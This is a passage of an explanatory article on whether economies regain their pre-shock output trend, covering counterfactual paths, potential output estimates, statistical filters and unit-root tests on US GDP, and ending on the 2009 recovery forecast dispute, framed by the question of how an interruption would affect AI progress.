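# Return to trend or permanent output loss after economic shocks, and what the evidence implies for interrupted AI progress

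## What it means for an economy to recover

An economic recovery is the period after a recession, war, financial crisis, pandemic or other shock in which a country's output rises again. Output may return to its counterfactual path, the one it would have followed without the shock, or it may resume its usual growth rate from a lower level and stay below that path permanently. For much of the twentieth century, economists assumed the first outcome. Cerra, Fatás and Saxena describe in *Hysteresis and Business Cycles* how economists studied long-run growth and recessions separately, treating recessions as temporary departures from a trend that they did not affect. The aftermath of the 2008 financial crisis cast doubt on this assumption, because a decade later GDP in many advanced economies was still clearly below its pre-crisis trend.

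People who study artificial intelligence (AI) ask the same question because a moratorium, a war or a shortage of chips could interrupt AI progress for months or years. The interruption would have little long-run effect if progress then ran faster than usual until it caught up with its earlier trend. If progress only resumed its old pace, every later advance would arrive late.

### Output, its logarithm and its growth rate

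The standard measure of output is real gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what a country produces in a given period, adjusted for inflation. Real GDP tends to grow by a percentage each year, and this growth compounds. On a chart with a linear scale, the line therefore gets steeper over time, and a severe recession in the nineteenth century looks much smaller than a mild one in the twenty-first.

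Economists plot the logarithm of GDP so that growth at a constant percentage rate appears as a straight line. An axis on which equal distances represent equal ratios gives the same picture. James Hamilton explains why economists use logs in Econbrowser's *Use of logarithms in economics*. A vertical step of 0.01 on a log chart is very nearly a 1 percent change anywhere on the chart. Logs also treat rises and falls symmetrically, so a gain of 0.5 in logs followed by a loss of 0.5 cancels exactly, whereas an investment that gains 50 percent and then loses 50 percent ends up a quarter below its starting value. Because of the same asymmetry in percentages, an economy that has shrunk by 10 percent has to grow by 11.1 percent to regain its former size.

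Over long periods, some countries' GDP looks nearly straight on such a chart. British GDP grew by an average of 2.02 percent a year between 1875 and 2023, according to *Unit 3 Aggregate demand and the multiplier model*, a chapter of CORE Econ's free online textbook. At that rate output doubles about every 35 years, by the rule of thumb of dividing 70 by the growth rate. *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth* (Jones, 2023) found that a line rising 2 percent a year closely fits US GDP per person over a century and a half. Not every country grows this steadily. Japan's GDP grew by almost 9 percent a year in the 25 years after the Second World War, but has grown by about half a percent a year since 1990.

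The height of the line at any date is the level of output, and its slope is the growth rate. CORE Econ's *Unit 9 Uneven development on a global scale* explains, in comparing countries, that a country can have a steep line and still be poor. Similarly, a country can grow at a healthy rate while its output is below its own counterfactual path.

### Three paths after a shock

In the summer of 2009, during the financial crisis, economists at the European Commission described three possible aftermaths in a VoxEU column: full recovery, a permanent loss in the level of output, and a continuously widening loss. In the first, output grows faster than normal until it returns to the counterfactual path. In the second, growth returns to normal but the lost output is never made up, so on a log chart output runs parallel to the counterfactual path and below it. In the third, growth settles at a lower rate,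 and the gap widens for as long as growth stays lower.

The column's examples are Mexico after 1994 for a full recovery, South Korea after 1997 for a level loss, and Japan after 1991 for a widening loss. It also counts Sweden after its 1991 crisis as a full recovery, but the European Commission's *Impact of the current economic and financial crisis on potential output* (2009) uses Sweden to illustrate a return to normal growth with a lasting effect on the level of output. Assigning a country to one of the three paths requires a judgement about what its output would have been without the shock, and reasonable judgements differ.

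To avoid the difficulty, suppose that an economy has been growing by 2 percent a year when a shock suddenly removes 10 percent of its output. That growth rate is realistic for a rich country. The US Congressional Budget Office's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) projects that the country's sustainable output will grow by 2.1 percent a year until 2030 and 1.8 percent after that. If output is 100 just before the shock, it drops to 90, while the counterfactual path continues from 100 at 2 percent a year. On the first path, output grows by 4 percent a year until it has caught up, and on the third, growth settles at 1.5 percent. The gap is the percentage by which output falls short of the counterfactual path. The lag is how many years later the economy reaches its current level of output than it would have on the counterfactual path.

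| Path after the shock | Gap after 5 years | Gap after 10 years | Gap after 20 years | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full return to trend (4% growth, then 2%) | 0.8% | 0 | 0 | 0.4 years after 5 years, then none |
| Normal growth from a lower level (2%) | 10% | 10% | 10% | 5.3 years throughout |
| Lower growth for good (1.5%) | 12.2% | 14.3% | 18.4% | 6.6 years, then 7.8, then 10.3 |

On the log chart, a loss of 10 percent is a vertical drop of 0.105, and the counterfactual path climbs 0.0198 a year. Dividing the drop by the annual climb gives a lag of 5.3 years. The same percentage loss causes a longer delay in an economy that grows more slowly. After losing a tenth of its output, an economy that normally grows by 7 percent a year would be about a year and a half late, and one that grows by 1 percent would be more than ten years late.

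On the second path, the percentage gap stays constant, but the missing output grows with the economy, from 10 units a year at the time of the shock to about 15 two decades later. On the third path, growth is half a percentage point slower. That difference would be hard to notice in any single year, but it nearly doubles the original percentage gap within 20 years.

The economy loses output on the first path too. Growing at 4 percent, it needs almost five and a half years to catch up, and the output missing in the meantime adds up to more than a quarter of a year's production. That output is never made up, because a return to trend closes the gap without going above it. *From recession to normalcy* (Fatás and Mihov, 2013) adds up shortfalls of this kind for American recessions since 1950. By the end of 2012, with the recovery still unfinished, the shortfall from the cycle that began in 2007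 had reached about 22 percent of a year's GDP. More than three-quarters of it came during the slow recovery rather than the recession itself.

Real economies often end up between the first two paths. *The shape of business cycles*, by Kohlscheen, Moessner and Rees, found that in 12 advanced economies between 1970 and 2021, on average half of the fall in GDP during a recession persisted. If half of the 10 percent loss in the example persisted, the economy would stay 5 percent below its counterfactual path, or about 2.6 years behind it.

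### Signs of recovery that are compatible with permanent loss

News reports tend to announce a recovery when output passes its previous peak. Fatás and Mihov reject that measure because the trend keeps rising during a recession, so regaining the peak does not bring an economy back to normal. On the second path in the example, output passes its previous peak of 100 after 5.3 years, but by then the counterfactual path has risen to 111 and the economy is still 10 percent below it. On the third path, output passes 100 after about seven years, when the gap is already 13 percent and widening.

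The Great Depression shows how much the date of a recovery can depend on whether output is compared with its earlier peak or its earlier trend. *The Facts of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2015) reports that American GDP per person fell by nearly 20 percent in four years and was passing its earlier peak by 1939. Had it grown by 2 percent a year from 1929, it would have been about 22 percent above that peak by then, which implies a remaining shortfall of about 18 percent. Jones nevertheless calls the Depression temporary, with good reason, because the same trend line fits the decades before it and the decades after the war. GDP per person did return to trend, but well after it had regained its old peak.

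Normal growth is an equally weak sign of recovery. On the second path, growth is back at 2 percent from the first year onward, but the loss is permanent. Part of the confusion comes from the word "recession", for which CORE Econ gives two definitions. The National Bureau of Economic Research, the private body that dates American business cycles, counts a recession as over once output starts to grow again. Under the other definition, a recession lasts until output is back at its normal level. This is closer to what most people mean, but someone has to decide what level is normal. By the Bureau's dating, the American recession that began in 2007 ended in June 2009. According to Fatás and Mihov, the recovery was still incomplete four years later.

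The fall in US output after 2008 looks like a permanent loss. CORE Econ's *Unit 8 Economic dynamics* projects GDP per person forward at its 2000 to 2007 growth rate. Actual GDP per person fell below this trend in the crisis, then grew at roughly the trend rate without catching up. At the end of 2023 it was around $67,000 in 2017 prices, compared with more than $70,000 on the trend. The crisis may not have caused all of this gap, since growth might have slowed anyway.

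### Labour, capital and technology

To say why one economy regains its path and another does not, it helps to know what output is made from. Economists summarise this in a production function, an equation that links a country's output to the inputs behind it. The version in Jones's 2015 paper is

Y = A × M × K^α × H^(1−α)

where Y is output, K is physical capital (machines, buildings, roads) and H is labour, adjusted for the skills of the workforce. A is the stock of knowledge, and M is everything else that affects how much an economy gets out of its inputs, such as how well it matches workers and machines to the tasks where they are most useful. A and M together make up total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not account for. Hardly anyone believes that a whole economy literally obeys such an equation, as Jones readily admits. It is a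 lens for looking at the data.

The exponent α measures how strongly output responds to capital. Economists usually infer it from the share of income that goes to owners of capital, which averaged about 34 percent in the United States between 1948 and 2000. With α at one third, the 10 percent loss in the example could come from a 10 percent fall in TFP, the loss of about 15 percent of labour, or the destruction of about 27 percent of the capital stock. These three economies would have the same GDP on the day after the shock but quite different prospects.

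Total factor productivity (TFP) accounts for most of the trend line's slope over the long run. Jones (2023) attributes 1.3 of the 2 percentage points of annual growth in US GDP per person since the 1950s to TFP, 0.5 to better education and skills, and 0.2 to a rising share of people in work. The ratio of capital to output adds nothing because the two have grown in step. Lasting differences between countries after a crisis should therefore come mainly from TFP. Consistent with this, the Commission economists writing on VoxEU reported that TFP growth explained the differing outcomes of earlier crises better than labour market performance did.

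A further distinction is between what a shock destroys and what it leaves idle. It depends on potential output, the amount an economy can produce when labour and capital are in normal use, which CBO describes as the maximum sustainable output. According to *CBO's Economic Forecast* (Betz, 2025), the agency estimates potential output mainly from the potential labour force, the services that the capital stock provides and the potential level of TFP. When a factory closes for lack of customers, actual output falls but potential output does not, because the building, the machines and the people who know how to run them are still there. When a bomb destroys the factory, potential output falls too.

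An economy's actual output can equal its potential output without the economy having recovered, because potential output can fall. *The Economic Scars of Crises and Recessions* (Cerra and Saxena, 2018) points out that the gap between the two closed in the United States after 2008 because forecasters lowered their estimates of potential GDP, not because actual GDP rose to the earlier estimates. The San Francisco Fed (2020) reached a similar result with a statistical method that separates trend from cycle. It estimated that American GDP was back on trend in 2017 but was still nearly 2 percent lower at the end of 2019 than it would have been without the crisis, because the trend had dropped.

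Recovery depends on which inputs a shock removed and whether it destroyed them or only left them unused. Idle workers can return to work as soon as employers want them, unless they have lost their skills or stopped looking. Destroyed capital takes longer to recover because someone has to save and invest to replace it, but the plans for a destroyed factory usually survive. A country that missed several years of new technology can adopt what other countries developed in the meantime.

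Research that nobody did anywhere is different, because there is nothing to rehire or copy. Its absence also leaves no visible damage. Suppose output in the example economy stays at 100 for 5.3 years instead of collapsing, then resumes growing at 2 percent a year. Output never falls below its old peak, and there need not be any idle workers or ruined buildings, but once growth resumes, output follows the same path as in the economy that lost a tenth of its output overnight and never made it up.

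## How the counterfactual path is chosen

Nobody can observe the output an economy would have had without a shock, so every estimate of the loss depends on the counterfactual path chosen. For the United States a decade after 2007, defensible methods give losses ranging from almost zero to about 15 percent of GDP. Economists build the path in five main ways, each of which can overstate or understate the loss.

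### Extending the earlier trend

The simplest method is to fit a straight line to the logarithm of GDP before the shock and extend it past the shock. The result depends heavily on which years are used to fit the line. Suppose an economy with a sustainable growth rate of 2 percent a year grows by 3 percent a year in a three-year boom before a recession. When the recession begins, a line fitted to the boom is about 3 percent above the sustainable path, and it then rises a percentage point a year too fast. Ten years later, the economy would appear to be about 12 percent below the line even if it had fully returned to its sustainable path.

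Blanchard, Cerutti and Summers (2015), in *Inflation and Activity*, tried to avoid such errors in their study of 122 recessions in 23 advanced countries. They left out the two years before each recession, and more if credit had been growing unusually fast, since a credit boom can be unsustainable even when output growth looks normal. They then fitted the trend line to the preceding four or ten years. The shorter window better captures recent changes in the trend but is more easily distorted by a cyclical upswing. To avoid finding losses that were not there, they also lowered the slope of each line by one standard deviation of the estimate.

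A slowdown that is already under way needs a separate correction. Growth in most rich countries has declined since the 1960s, so a straight line fitted to old data tends to run above later output whether or not a recession occurs. Blanchard and colleagues estimated the average slowdown by regressing log GDP on time and time squared. If the coefficient on the squared term is c, the curve departs from a straight line by c × n² after n quarters, and they lowered each trend accordingly. This substantially reduced the number of recessions that seemed to leave output below trend. The choice of window and starting point mattered much less, and whichever they used, average output three to seven years after the recession was below the adjusted trend in 66 to 73 percent of cases. The correction could remove too much, because it leaves out of the measured loss any part of the long slowdown that recessions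 caused.

### Forecasts made before the shock

A forecast published before the shock can serve as the counterfactual path instead. It can allow for changes already in sight, such as a large generation nearing retirement, and the shock cannot have influenced it. But forecasts made before the same shock can differ. Coibion, Gorodnichenko and Ulate (2018), in *The Cyclical Sensitivity in Estimates of Potential Output*, collected forecasts of long-run American growth from before the financial crisis. CBO expected 2.6 percent a year, and the forecasting firm Macroeconomic Advisers expected 3.3 percent. Over ten years, that difference adds up to about 7 percent of GDP.

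Forecasters can also be wrong for reasons unrelated to the shock. In the second half of the 1990s, American productivity grew faster than CBO had expected, and the agency repeatedly raised its projections. If a crisis had struck in 1995, a comparison with that year's forecast would have understated the damage, because the forecast did not include the productivity boom that the crisis might have cut short. If forecasters miss a coming slowdown, the comparison overstates the damage, because growth would have fallen short of the forecast even without the crisis.

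### Official estimates of potential output

Public agencies often lower their estimates of potential output after a shock, which is how the American output gap closed after 2008. Between January 2007 and February 2014, CBO cut its projection of American potential output in 2017 by 7.3 percent, according to the agency's summary, reposted in beSpacific's *Revisions to CBO's Projection of Potential Output Since 2007*. The cut later grew to about 9 percent, and Brookings' *The Bad News in the CBO Report* attributes about half of that to trends that began before the recession. By 2017, the cut had reached about 11 percent.

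Some economists measure the damage by these revisions. Laurence Ball extended the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's (OECD) estimates of potential output for 2000 to 2009, then compared the result with the OECD's later estimates. The New Republic's *The Devastating, Long-Term Damage Caused by the Great Recession* reports his finding that American potential output in 2013 was 4.7 percent below its earlier trend. This method works only if the agencies lower their estimates because capacity has fallen, and not just because output has been low for a while.

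Coibion and colleagues tested whether they do. They collected estimates as first published by the Federal Reserve's staff, CBO, the OECD and the International Monetary Fund (IMF). They also collected measures of shocks that earlier research had already identified. Some of these, such as unexpected changes in interest rates or government spending, move output only temporarily. Others, such as changes in productivity or taxes, have lasting effects. They then regressed the growth of estimated potential output on current and past values of each shock:

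growth of estimated potential = α + φ₀ε(t) + φ₁ε(t−1) + … + error

Here ε is the shock, and the sum of the φ coefficients gives its effect on the estimated level of potential output. A good estimate should stay the same after a temporary shock and adjust promptly to a lasting one.

After an unexpected tightening of monetary policy, output dipped temporarily, but official estimates of potential output drifted down and stayed down. After a productivity shock, output changed at once, but the Federal Reserve's estimates took about two years to catch up. Most of the estimates behaved much like a moving average of recent GDP growth. The samples are short, and the response to oil shocks varied with the method, but the main pattern appeared in both the American and the international data. A downward revision of potential output therefore shows that output has been low for some time, but is weak evidence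 that it will stay low.

Official estimates of potential output can also be too high. *Measuring the Euro Area Output Gap* (Barigozzi, Lissona and Luciani, 2025) estimated potential output from 118 economic indicators and found that the euro area had less spare capacity between 2012 and 2024 than the European Commission and the IMF believed. On its estimates, the area grew slowly because potential output grew slowly, and more spending would have done little to speed up growth.

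### Statistical filters

A filter is a formula that splits a series into a smooth trend and a cycle without using any economic theory. The most common one is named after the economists Robert Hodrick and Edward Prescott. It chooses the trend τ that makes the following sum as small as possible, where y is the logarithm of output:

Σ (y(t) − τ(t))² + λ Σ [(τ(t+1) − τ(t)) − (τ(t) − τ(t−1))]²

The first term penalises a trend that deviates from the data, and the second penalises a trend whose growth rate changes quickly. The parameter λ sets the balance between them and is conventionally 1,600 for quarterly data.

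The filter uses data from both sides of each date, so low output after a shock pulls down the trend. Output returns to such a trend by construction, which is why Blanchard and colleagues rule out the filter for measuring lasting losses. The example economy loses 10 percent of its output overnight and never makes it up. With the usual λ and enough data on both sides, the filter puts output about 5 percent above trend just before the shock, about 5 percent below it just after, and back on trend after roughly three and a half years. Half of the loss appears as a boom that never happened, and the other half as a recession followed by a full recovery.

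Hamilton (2017), in *Why you should never use the Hodrick-Prescott filter*, objects to the filter on broader grounds. Many economic series resemble a random walk, in which past data don't predict the next change. When Hamilton applied the filter to stock prices and consumption, it produced elaborate cyclical patterns that were absent from the original data. The filter's trend for dates near the end of a sample also changes greatly once more data arrive. For example, the swings in American stock prices between 2000 and 2009 look temporary when the filter includes later years, but permanent when it uses only the data available at each date. Hamilton also estimated the λ that best fits the data and got values near 1 rather than 1,600.

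Hamilton instead uses a regression to forecast each quarter's value from the four most recent quarterly values available two years earlier. He treats the forecast as the trend and the forecast error as the cycle. This defines "cycle" more clearly, but it does not reveal permanent losses either. Two years after a sudden drop, the regression starts from the lower level, so most of the loss becomes part of the trend. Hamilton acknowledges that shocks lasting longer than two years become part of what he calls the trend. Moura (2022), in a comment also titled *Why you should never use the Hodrick-Prescott filter*, argues that Hamilton's method shares the main faults of the Hodrick-Prescott filter and that its trend lags the data by construction. Either filter may be useful for studying business cycles, but neither shows where output would have been without the shock.

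### Comparison with unaffected countries

An economist can also build a country's counterfactual path from other countries' output instead of the country's own past. The synthetic control method takes a pool of countries that escaped the shock and assigns them non-negative weights that sum to one. The weights are chosen so that the pool's weighted average tracks the affected country's output as closely as possible before the shock. After the shock, that average serves as the counterfactual path. As a check, the economist repeats the method for each unaffected country as if the shock had hit there. If the gaps between actual and counterfactual output are similar in size to the affected country's gap, that gap may be due to chance.

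The advantage is that a slowdown common to all the countries also lowers the counterfactual path. The method fails when the shock hits every country, so it is hard to apply to a global crisis or pandemic. It can also mislead when the shock spreads through trade, or when something unrelated later happens to a country with a large weight.

Coibion and colleagues compare the United States only with Canada, which had no serious financial crisis and a much milder recession. The labour force participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, fell by 3.2 points in the United States in the decade after 2007 and by 2 points or less in Canada. The Canadian decline was close to what CBO had projected for the United States before the crisis. This suggests that ageing explains more than half of the American decline and that the recession may explain much of the rest, although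 a comparison with one country cannot rule out other causes.

### The United States after 2007

The table compares American output around the end of 2016 with four counterfactual paths.

| Counterfactual path | Shortfall of actual output |
|---|---|
| Growth of 3.1% a year from early 2007, the average for 1977 to 2007 | About 15% |
| CBO's projection of January 2007 | About 11% |
| Estimate by Coibion and colleagues that removes temporary shocks | About 5% |
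| CBO's revised estimate of potential output | About 0 |

The 5 percent estimate comes from a statistical model of output growth and unemployment that separates shocks with permanent effects on output from those whose effects fade. Only the permanent ones count towards potential output. The model cannot determine the long-run growth rate, so Coibion and colleagues assumed 3.1 percent. In a published comment, Ramey (2018) accepts their criticism of official estimates but shows that this assumption produces the large gap. Actual output had grown more slowly than 3.1 percent for three decades. The same assumption puts output almost 12 percent above potential in 1988 and 6.6 percent below it in 2018. The 2018 figure implies that unemployment could settle at about 0.6 percent, lower than the United States has ever achieved. Ramey also found that their method lowered potential output after 2007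 by almost as much as CBO did.

Fernald, Hall and colleagues (2017), in *The Disappointing Recovery of Output after 2009*, instead estimated how output would have grown if unemployment had not changed. They used Okun's law, the regular relationship between changes in unemployment and output growth. In their data, a one-point fall in unemployment goes with about 2 percent more business output per person, so a five-point fall should add about 10 percent on top of normal growth. They subtracted this cyclical effect from actual growth and used the remainder as the counterfactual path.

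Business output per person grew by 1.7 percent a year from mid-2009 to mid-2016, but nearly all of that came from falling unemployment. Excluding that effect, growth was 0.3 percent a year, compared with 2.1 percent in the three previous recoveries. The shortfall of 1.8 points a year added up to 13.5 percent. This total is the gap in underlying growth between this recovery and earlier ones, not an estimate of the output the recession destroyed. By 2016, unemployment was back to normal and actual output was close to the counterfactual path, but the output lost in the meantime was very large.

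Slower productivity growth accounted for about 7 points of the shortfall and falling labour force participation for about 6. Fernald and colleagues argue that the recession caused little or none of either. They use statistical tests to date the slowdown in TFP growth to early 2006 or before, and they suspect that the boost from information technology had ended. Forecasters had predicted before the crisis that participation would fall as the baby boom generation retired and the long rise in women's employment levelled off.

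The timing is good evidence that the 15 percent figure overstates the damage, but it does not show that the damage was zero. A slowdown can begin before a recession and then get worse because of it, and TFP is so erratic from quarter to quarter that the added effect would be hard to detect. The method also treats the loss of workers who gave up looking for work as part of the trend, because the unemployment rate leaves them out. The Canadian comparison suggests there were some. A permanent loss above zero but well below 15 percent fits the evidence better than either extreme.

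### A checklist for claims of recovery

- Find out which path the claim uses, and whether it refers to total output or output per person.
- Look at the years behind the trend line. If they include a boom, the loss is probably overstated.
- Check whether growth was already slowing before the shock.
- If the path is an estimate of potential output, compare it with the last version published before the shock.
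- Disregard a return to trend if the trend comes from a filter that uses data from after the shock.
- Repeat the calculation with trend growth half a point higher and half a point lower. After ten years, each change moves the gap by about 5 percent of GDP, which is often enough to reverse the conclusion.

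## Whether GDP has a unit root

A counterfactual path shows how far output has fallen, but not whether it tends to recover. Economists have tested GDP data for that tendency since the early 1980s. If GDP is trend-stationary, the effects of every shock fade and output returns to a fixed trend. If it has a unit root, part of the effect of every shock on the level of output is permanent. Most of the tests use American data, and they still cannot distinguish between the two possibilities.

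### A 1 percent shock in two models

Let y(t) be the logarithm of real GDP in year t. In the simplest trend-stationary model, output is a straight line plus a deviation c that shrinks over time:

y(t) = α + βt + c(t), where c(t) = ρ × c(t−1) + ε(t)

Here β is the normal growth rate and ε(t) is the new shock in year t. The autoregressive coefficient ρ is the fraction of last year's deviation that remains this year, and it has to be below 1. If ρ equals 1, deviations never shrink, and the two equations reduce to one:

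y(t) = y(t−1) + β + ε(t)

This is a random walk with drift. Output each year is last year's output plus normal growth plus a new shock, and it has no tendency to return to a trend line. Forecasters also use this equation for the cost of technologies.

Suppose a single shock lowers output by 1 percent and no others follow. If ρ is 0.9, output is 0.9 percent below its old path after one year, 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 percent below after two, and 0.9ⁿ percent below after n years.

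| Years after the shock | Gap if ρ = 0.9 | Gap if ρ = 0.97 | Gap if ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90% | 0.97% | 1% |
| 5 | 0.59% | 0.86% | 1% |
| 10 | 0.35% | 0.74% | 1% |
| 20 | 0.12% | 0.54% | 1% |
| 50 | 0.01% | 0.22% | 1% |

The choice of ρ also changes the growth forecast after a recession. If ρ is 0.9, a tenth of the gap closes each year, so an economy 10 percent below trend should grow about a percentage point faster than normal in the following year. If ρ is 1, it should grow at its normal rate, however deep the recession was.

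A series can have a unit root without being a pure random walk. Suppose that part of each shock reverses in the following year:

y(t) = y(t−1) + β + ε(t) − θ × ε(t−1)

A 1 percent fall now leaves output 1 − θ percent lower from the next year onward. If θ is 0.8, four-fifths of the loss disappears within a year and the rest is permanent, but the series still has a unit root. *Are Output Fluctuations Transitory?* (Campbell and Mankiw 1987) uses this equation to show that a unit root is compatible with both large and small lasting effects. The lasting effect can exceed the original shock, because a quarter of weak growth is often followed by another.

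### The Dickey-Fuller test

The statisticians David Dickey and Wayne Fuller developed the standard test for a unit root in the 1970s. Nelson and Murray (1997), in *The Uncertain Trend in U.S. GDP*, describe it as a regression of output on its own previous value, a time trend and some past growth rates:

y(t) = ρ × y(t−1) + a + bt + φ₁Δy(t−1) + … + φₖΔy(t−k) + ε(t)

Δy is the growth rate, and the k lagged growth terms account for short-run momentum. The economist assumes that ρ is 1, then checks whether the estimate of ρ is too far below 1 to be due to chance. The test statistic is the estimate minus 1, divided by its standard error.

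The usual critical values for such a statistic would be misleading here, because the estimate of ρ comes out too low. A line fitted to a random walk runs through the middle of the data, so the series seems to keep returning to it. In Campbell and Mankiw's example, an economist who removes a fitted trend from 100 quarters of random-walk data would typically estimate ρ at about 0.91 and conclude that only 2 percent of a shock remains after ten years, when all of it does. Dickey and Fuller calculated stricter thresholds to account for this bias. To reject a unit root at the 5 percent level in a large sample, the statistic must be below −3.41, compared with about −1.64 in an ordinary one-sided test.

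If a test fails to reject a unit root, an economy with a unit root could easily have produced the data, but a trend-stationary economy might have produced them too. Other tests take trend stationarity as the null hypothesis, and both kinds of test can fail to reject their nulls on the same data. In Econbrowser's *Interesting Econometric Result of the Day*, Menzie Chinn recalls that this happened when he and Yin-Wong Cheung tested quarterly American GDP from the end of World War II to 1994.

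A test's power is how often it rejects a unit root when there isn't one. Power is low when ρ is close to 1. If the true ρ is 0.97, a shock takes 23 years to fade by half, so 50 years of data cover little more than two halvings. The test would reject a unit root hardly more often than if ρ were exactly 1.

### Evidence for and against permanent shocks

Until about 1980, economists of very different schools modelled output as returning to a fixed trend. The early studies used gross national product (GNP), which for the United States is nearly the same as GDP. *Permanent and Transitory Components in Macroeconomic Fluctuations* (Campbell and Mankiw, 1987) describes a typical model, estimated by Olivier Blanchard in 1981, in which only 8 percent of a shock remained after five years.

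Charles Nelson and Charles Plosser challenged this view in 1982. They applied the Dickey-Fuller test to annual American series covering 60 to 120 years, including real GNP from 1909 to 1970, and could not reject a unit root in many of them. They also suggested that permanent movements contributed more to fluctuations in output than temporary ones. Changes in interest rates and government spending presumably have only temporary effects, so they inferred that real shocks, such as changes in technology, mattered more than economists had thought.

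Campbell and Mankiw measured the lasting effect instead of only testing for it. They asked how much a forecast of GNP five or ten years ahead should be revised when output today is 1 percent lower than expected. Using quarterly data from 1947 to 1985, they estimated 16 models in which growth depends on up to three of its own past values and up to three past shocks. In most of the models, the revision settled between 1.3 and 1.9 percent, more than the initial shortfall. In three of the more complex models, output returned to trend, but 40 to 60 percent of the shock remained after five years. In annual data going back to 1869, however, the best-fitting models implied a lasting effect of only about 0.15 percent. Campbell and Mankiw attribute this largely to the figures for the years before 1929, whose quality is disputed.

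John Cochrane doubted that such models could measure long-run effects at all. Economists choose them for how well they predict the next quarter, and a model can do that well while missing a slow return to trend over many years. Cochrane (1988), in *How Big is the Random Walk in GNP?*, therefore compared changes in output over long and short periods directly:

V(k) = Var[y(t+k) − y(t)] ÷ (k × Var[y(t+1) − y(t)])

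In a random walk, the change over k years is the sum of k independent yearly changes, so its variance is k times as large as that of a yearly change and V equals 1. In a trend-stationary series, output stays near its trend line, so the variance of the k-year change levels off and V falls towards zero as k grows. For series between these two cases, V at long horizons measures the share of the variance of growth that comes from a random-walk component. Cochrane found that much of the movement in American GNP reversed over long periods, which implies a much smaller permanent component than Campbell and Mankiw estimated.

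Two later findings limit how widely this result applies. Cogley (1990), in *International Evidence on the Size of the Random Walk in Output*, calculated the ratio for nine rich countries from 1871 to 1985 and found that, among them, only the United States had such stable long-run growth. The ratio also depends on the period. In their second paper, Campbell and Mankiw calculated a ten-year ratio of 0.85 for quarterly US GNP from 1952 to 1984. In simulated samples of the same length, the ratio averaged 0.67 for a random walk, because the estimate is biased downward, and 0.43 for Blanchard's trend-stationary model. American output therefore looked at least as persistent as a random walk, but the ratio varied so much between random-walk samples that the comparison is weak evidence.

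### Breaks in the trend

Pierre Perron proposed in 1989 that the Great Depression had distorted the test results. If output follows a fixed trend that drops permanently in 1929, a test that allows only for an unbroken trend will wrongly indicate a unit root. Perron added a variable to the Dickey-Fuller regression that is 0 up to 1929 and 1 afterwards, and with it he rejected a unit root in Nelson and Plosser's GNP series. On this account, the 1929 drop was the only permanent shock to US output between 1909 and 1970. Eric Zivot and Donald Andrews objected that Perron had picked the date after seeing the data. They used a procedure that searches for the break date, which also selected 1929, and they too rejected a unit root.

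By the mid-1990s, several researchers had extended the series back to 1870 and forward to their own time, and they rejected a unit root without having to assume a break in the trend. This result is consistent with the eventual return of American GDP per person to its pre-Depression trend.

Nelson and Murray replied that the tests can reject a unit root even when GDP has one. They simulated GDP series with a unit root, based on postwar growth, and lowered output by between a tenth and a third in 1930 only. This drop disappeared the next year, while all other shocks were permanent. The tests still rejected a unit root with high probability, because a collapse followed by a rebound resembles a strong pull back to trend, and a single large one can outweigh decades of ordinary years. Between 1930 and 1945, the actual economy went through a depression and a war, and output varied about four times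 as much as it did afterwards.

Choosing the number of lagged growth terms causes further false rejections. Many researchers start with a long list of lags and drop those that seem unimportant. When Nelson and Murray did this with artificial data containing a unit root and no outlier, a test that should have rejected the unit root 5 percent of the time rejected it about 10 percent of the time. Searching for a break distorted the results more, with the estimated break appearing statistically significant in over 90 percent of samples, though none contained one.

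In postwar data alone, which avoid the turmoil of 1930 to 1945, Nelson and Murray found no good evidence against a unit root. They also noted that a straight trend line through the years 1946 to 1994 puts the economy below trend for most of the period until 1963, above it for the next 20 years, and 8 percent below it in 1994, when the economy was close to full employment and the Federal Reserve was worried about inflation. This is a fair objection to a straight trend, but a weaker one to a trend that bends to match the slowdown in annual growth, from 3.9 percent before 1973 to 2.4 percent after it. When Nelson and Murray allowed for a bend and corrected for the choice of lags, they found that a unit-root economy would produce results like the actual ones about 27 to 36 percent of the time. That is far too often to reject a unit root, though it does not rule out a trend with a bend.

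### Why more tests do not settle it

The full abstract of Christiano and Eichenbaum's (1989) *Unit Roots in Real GNP: Do We Know, and Do We Care?* is "No, and maybe not." They argue that a trend-stationary series and a series with a unit root differ only in whether a shock today should change the forecast for the infinitely distant future. No finite record can show this, so economists have to infer the long run from the short run, and the inference depends on the model. In postwar data, a model with two past growth rates and two past shocks points to a unit root, but with three of each, GNP appears to be trend-stationary. Neither economic theory nor the data give a convincing reason to prefer one model to the other.

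Rudebusch (1993), in *The Uncertain Unit Root in Real GNP*, showed that trend-stationary and unit-root models can differ greatly about the effect of a shock within five years. He fitted one model of each kind to American GNP per person from 1948 to 1988, and both fitted well. In the trend-stationary model, 15 percent of a shock remained after five years. In the unit-root model, the shock had grown to 159 percent of its original size. Rudebusch then generated 10,000 artificial samples from each model and ran the Dickey-Fuller test on them. The statistic for the real data was −2.98. The unit-root model produced a value that low or lower in 15 percent of samples, and the trend-stationary model produced one that high or higher in 22 percent, so neither model can be rejected by the usual standards. Correcting the trend-stationary model for the downward bias in its coefficients raised the remaining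 share of the shock from 15 to 37 percent, still far below the unit-root model's 159 percent.

Longer samples help less than one might expect, because for every unit-root model there is a trend-stationary model that behaves almost identically, and vice versa. Cochrane (1991), in *A critique of the application of unit root tests*, explains that any series with a unit root is the sum of a random walk and a stationary series, and the random walk can be arbitrarily small. Stock (1990), in *Unit Roots in Real GNP*, a comment on Christiano and Eichenbaum, generated random walks, fitted a stationary model to each, and then tested artificial data from the fitted models. The tests detected the absence of a unit root only 15 to 18 percent of the time, whether the samples had 50 observations or 400. With more data, the estimate of ρ comes closer to 1, so the fitted model becomes correspondingly harder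 to tell from a random walk.

Stock concluded that economists should ask about a shorter horizon. Christiano and Eichenbaum's preferred models differ on a shock's effect at an infinite horizon, but both imply that the effect after three years is 80 to 150 percent of the initial shock. That is much more than economists had believed a decade earlier, and it holds with or without a unit root. Even so, neither model was much use for forecasting, since both predicted three-year growth about as well as assuming the postwar average.

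### The recovery forecast of 2009

In early 2009, the choice between the two models became a public argument. President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers had forecast that real GDP would be 15.6 percent higher in 2013 than in 2008, according to Consulting by RPM (2014), an economics blog critical of the forecast's defenders. This meant average growth of 2.9 percent a year, which required a strong rebound because the period began with a severe recession. Greg Mankiw, who had written the 1987 papers with John Campbell, objected on his blog that GDP probably had a unit root, in which case there was little reason to expect such a rebound.

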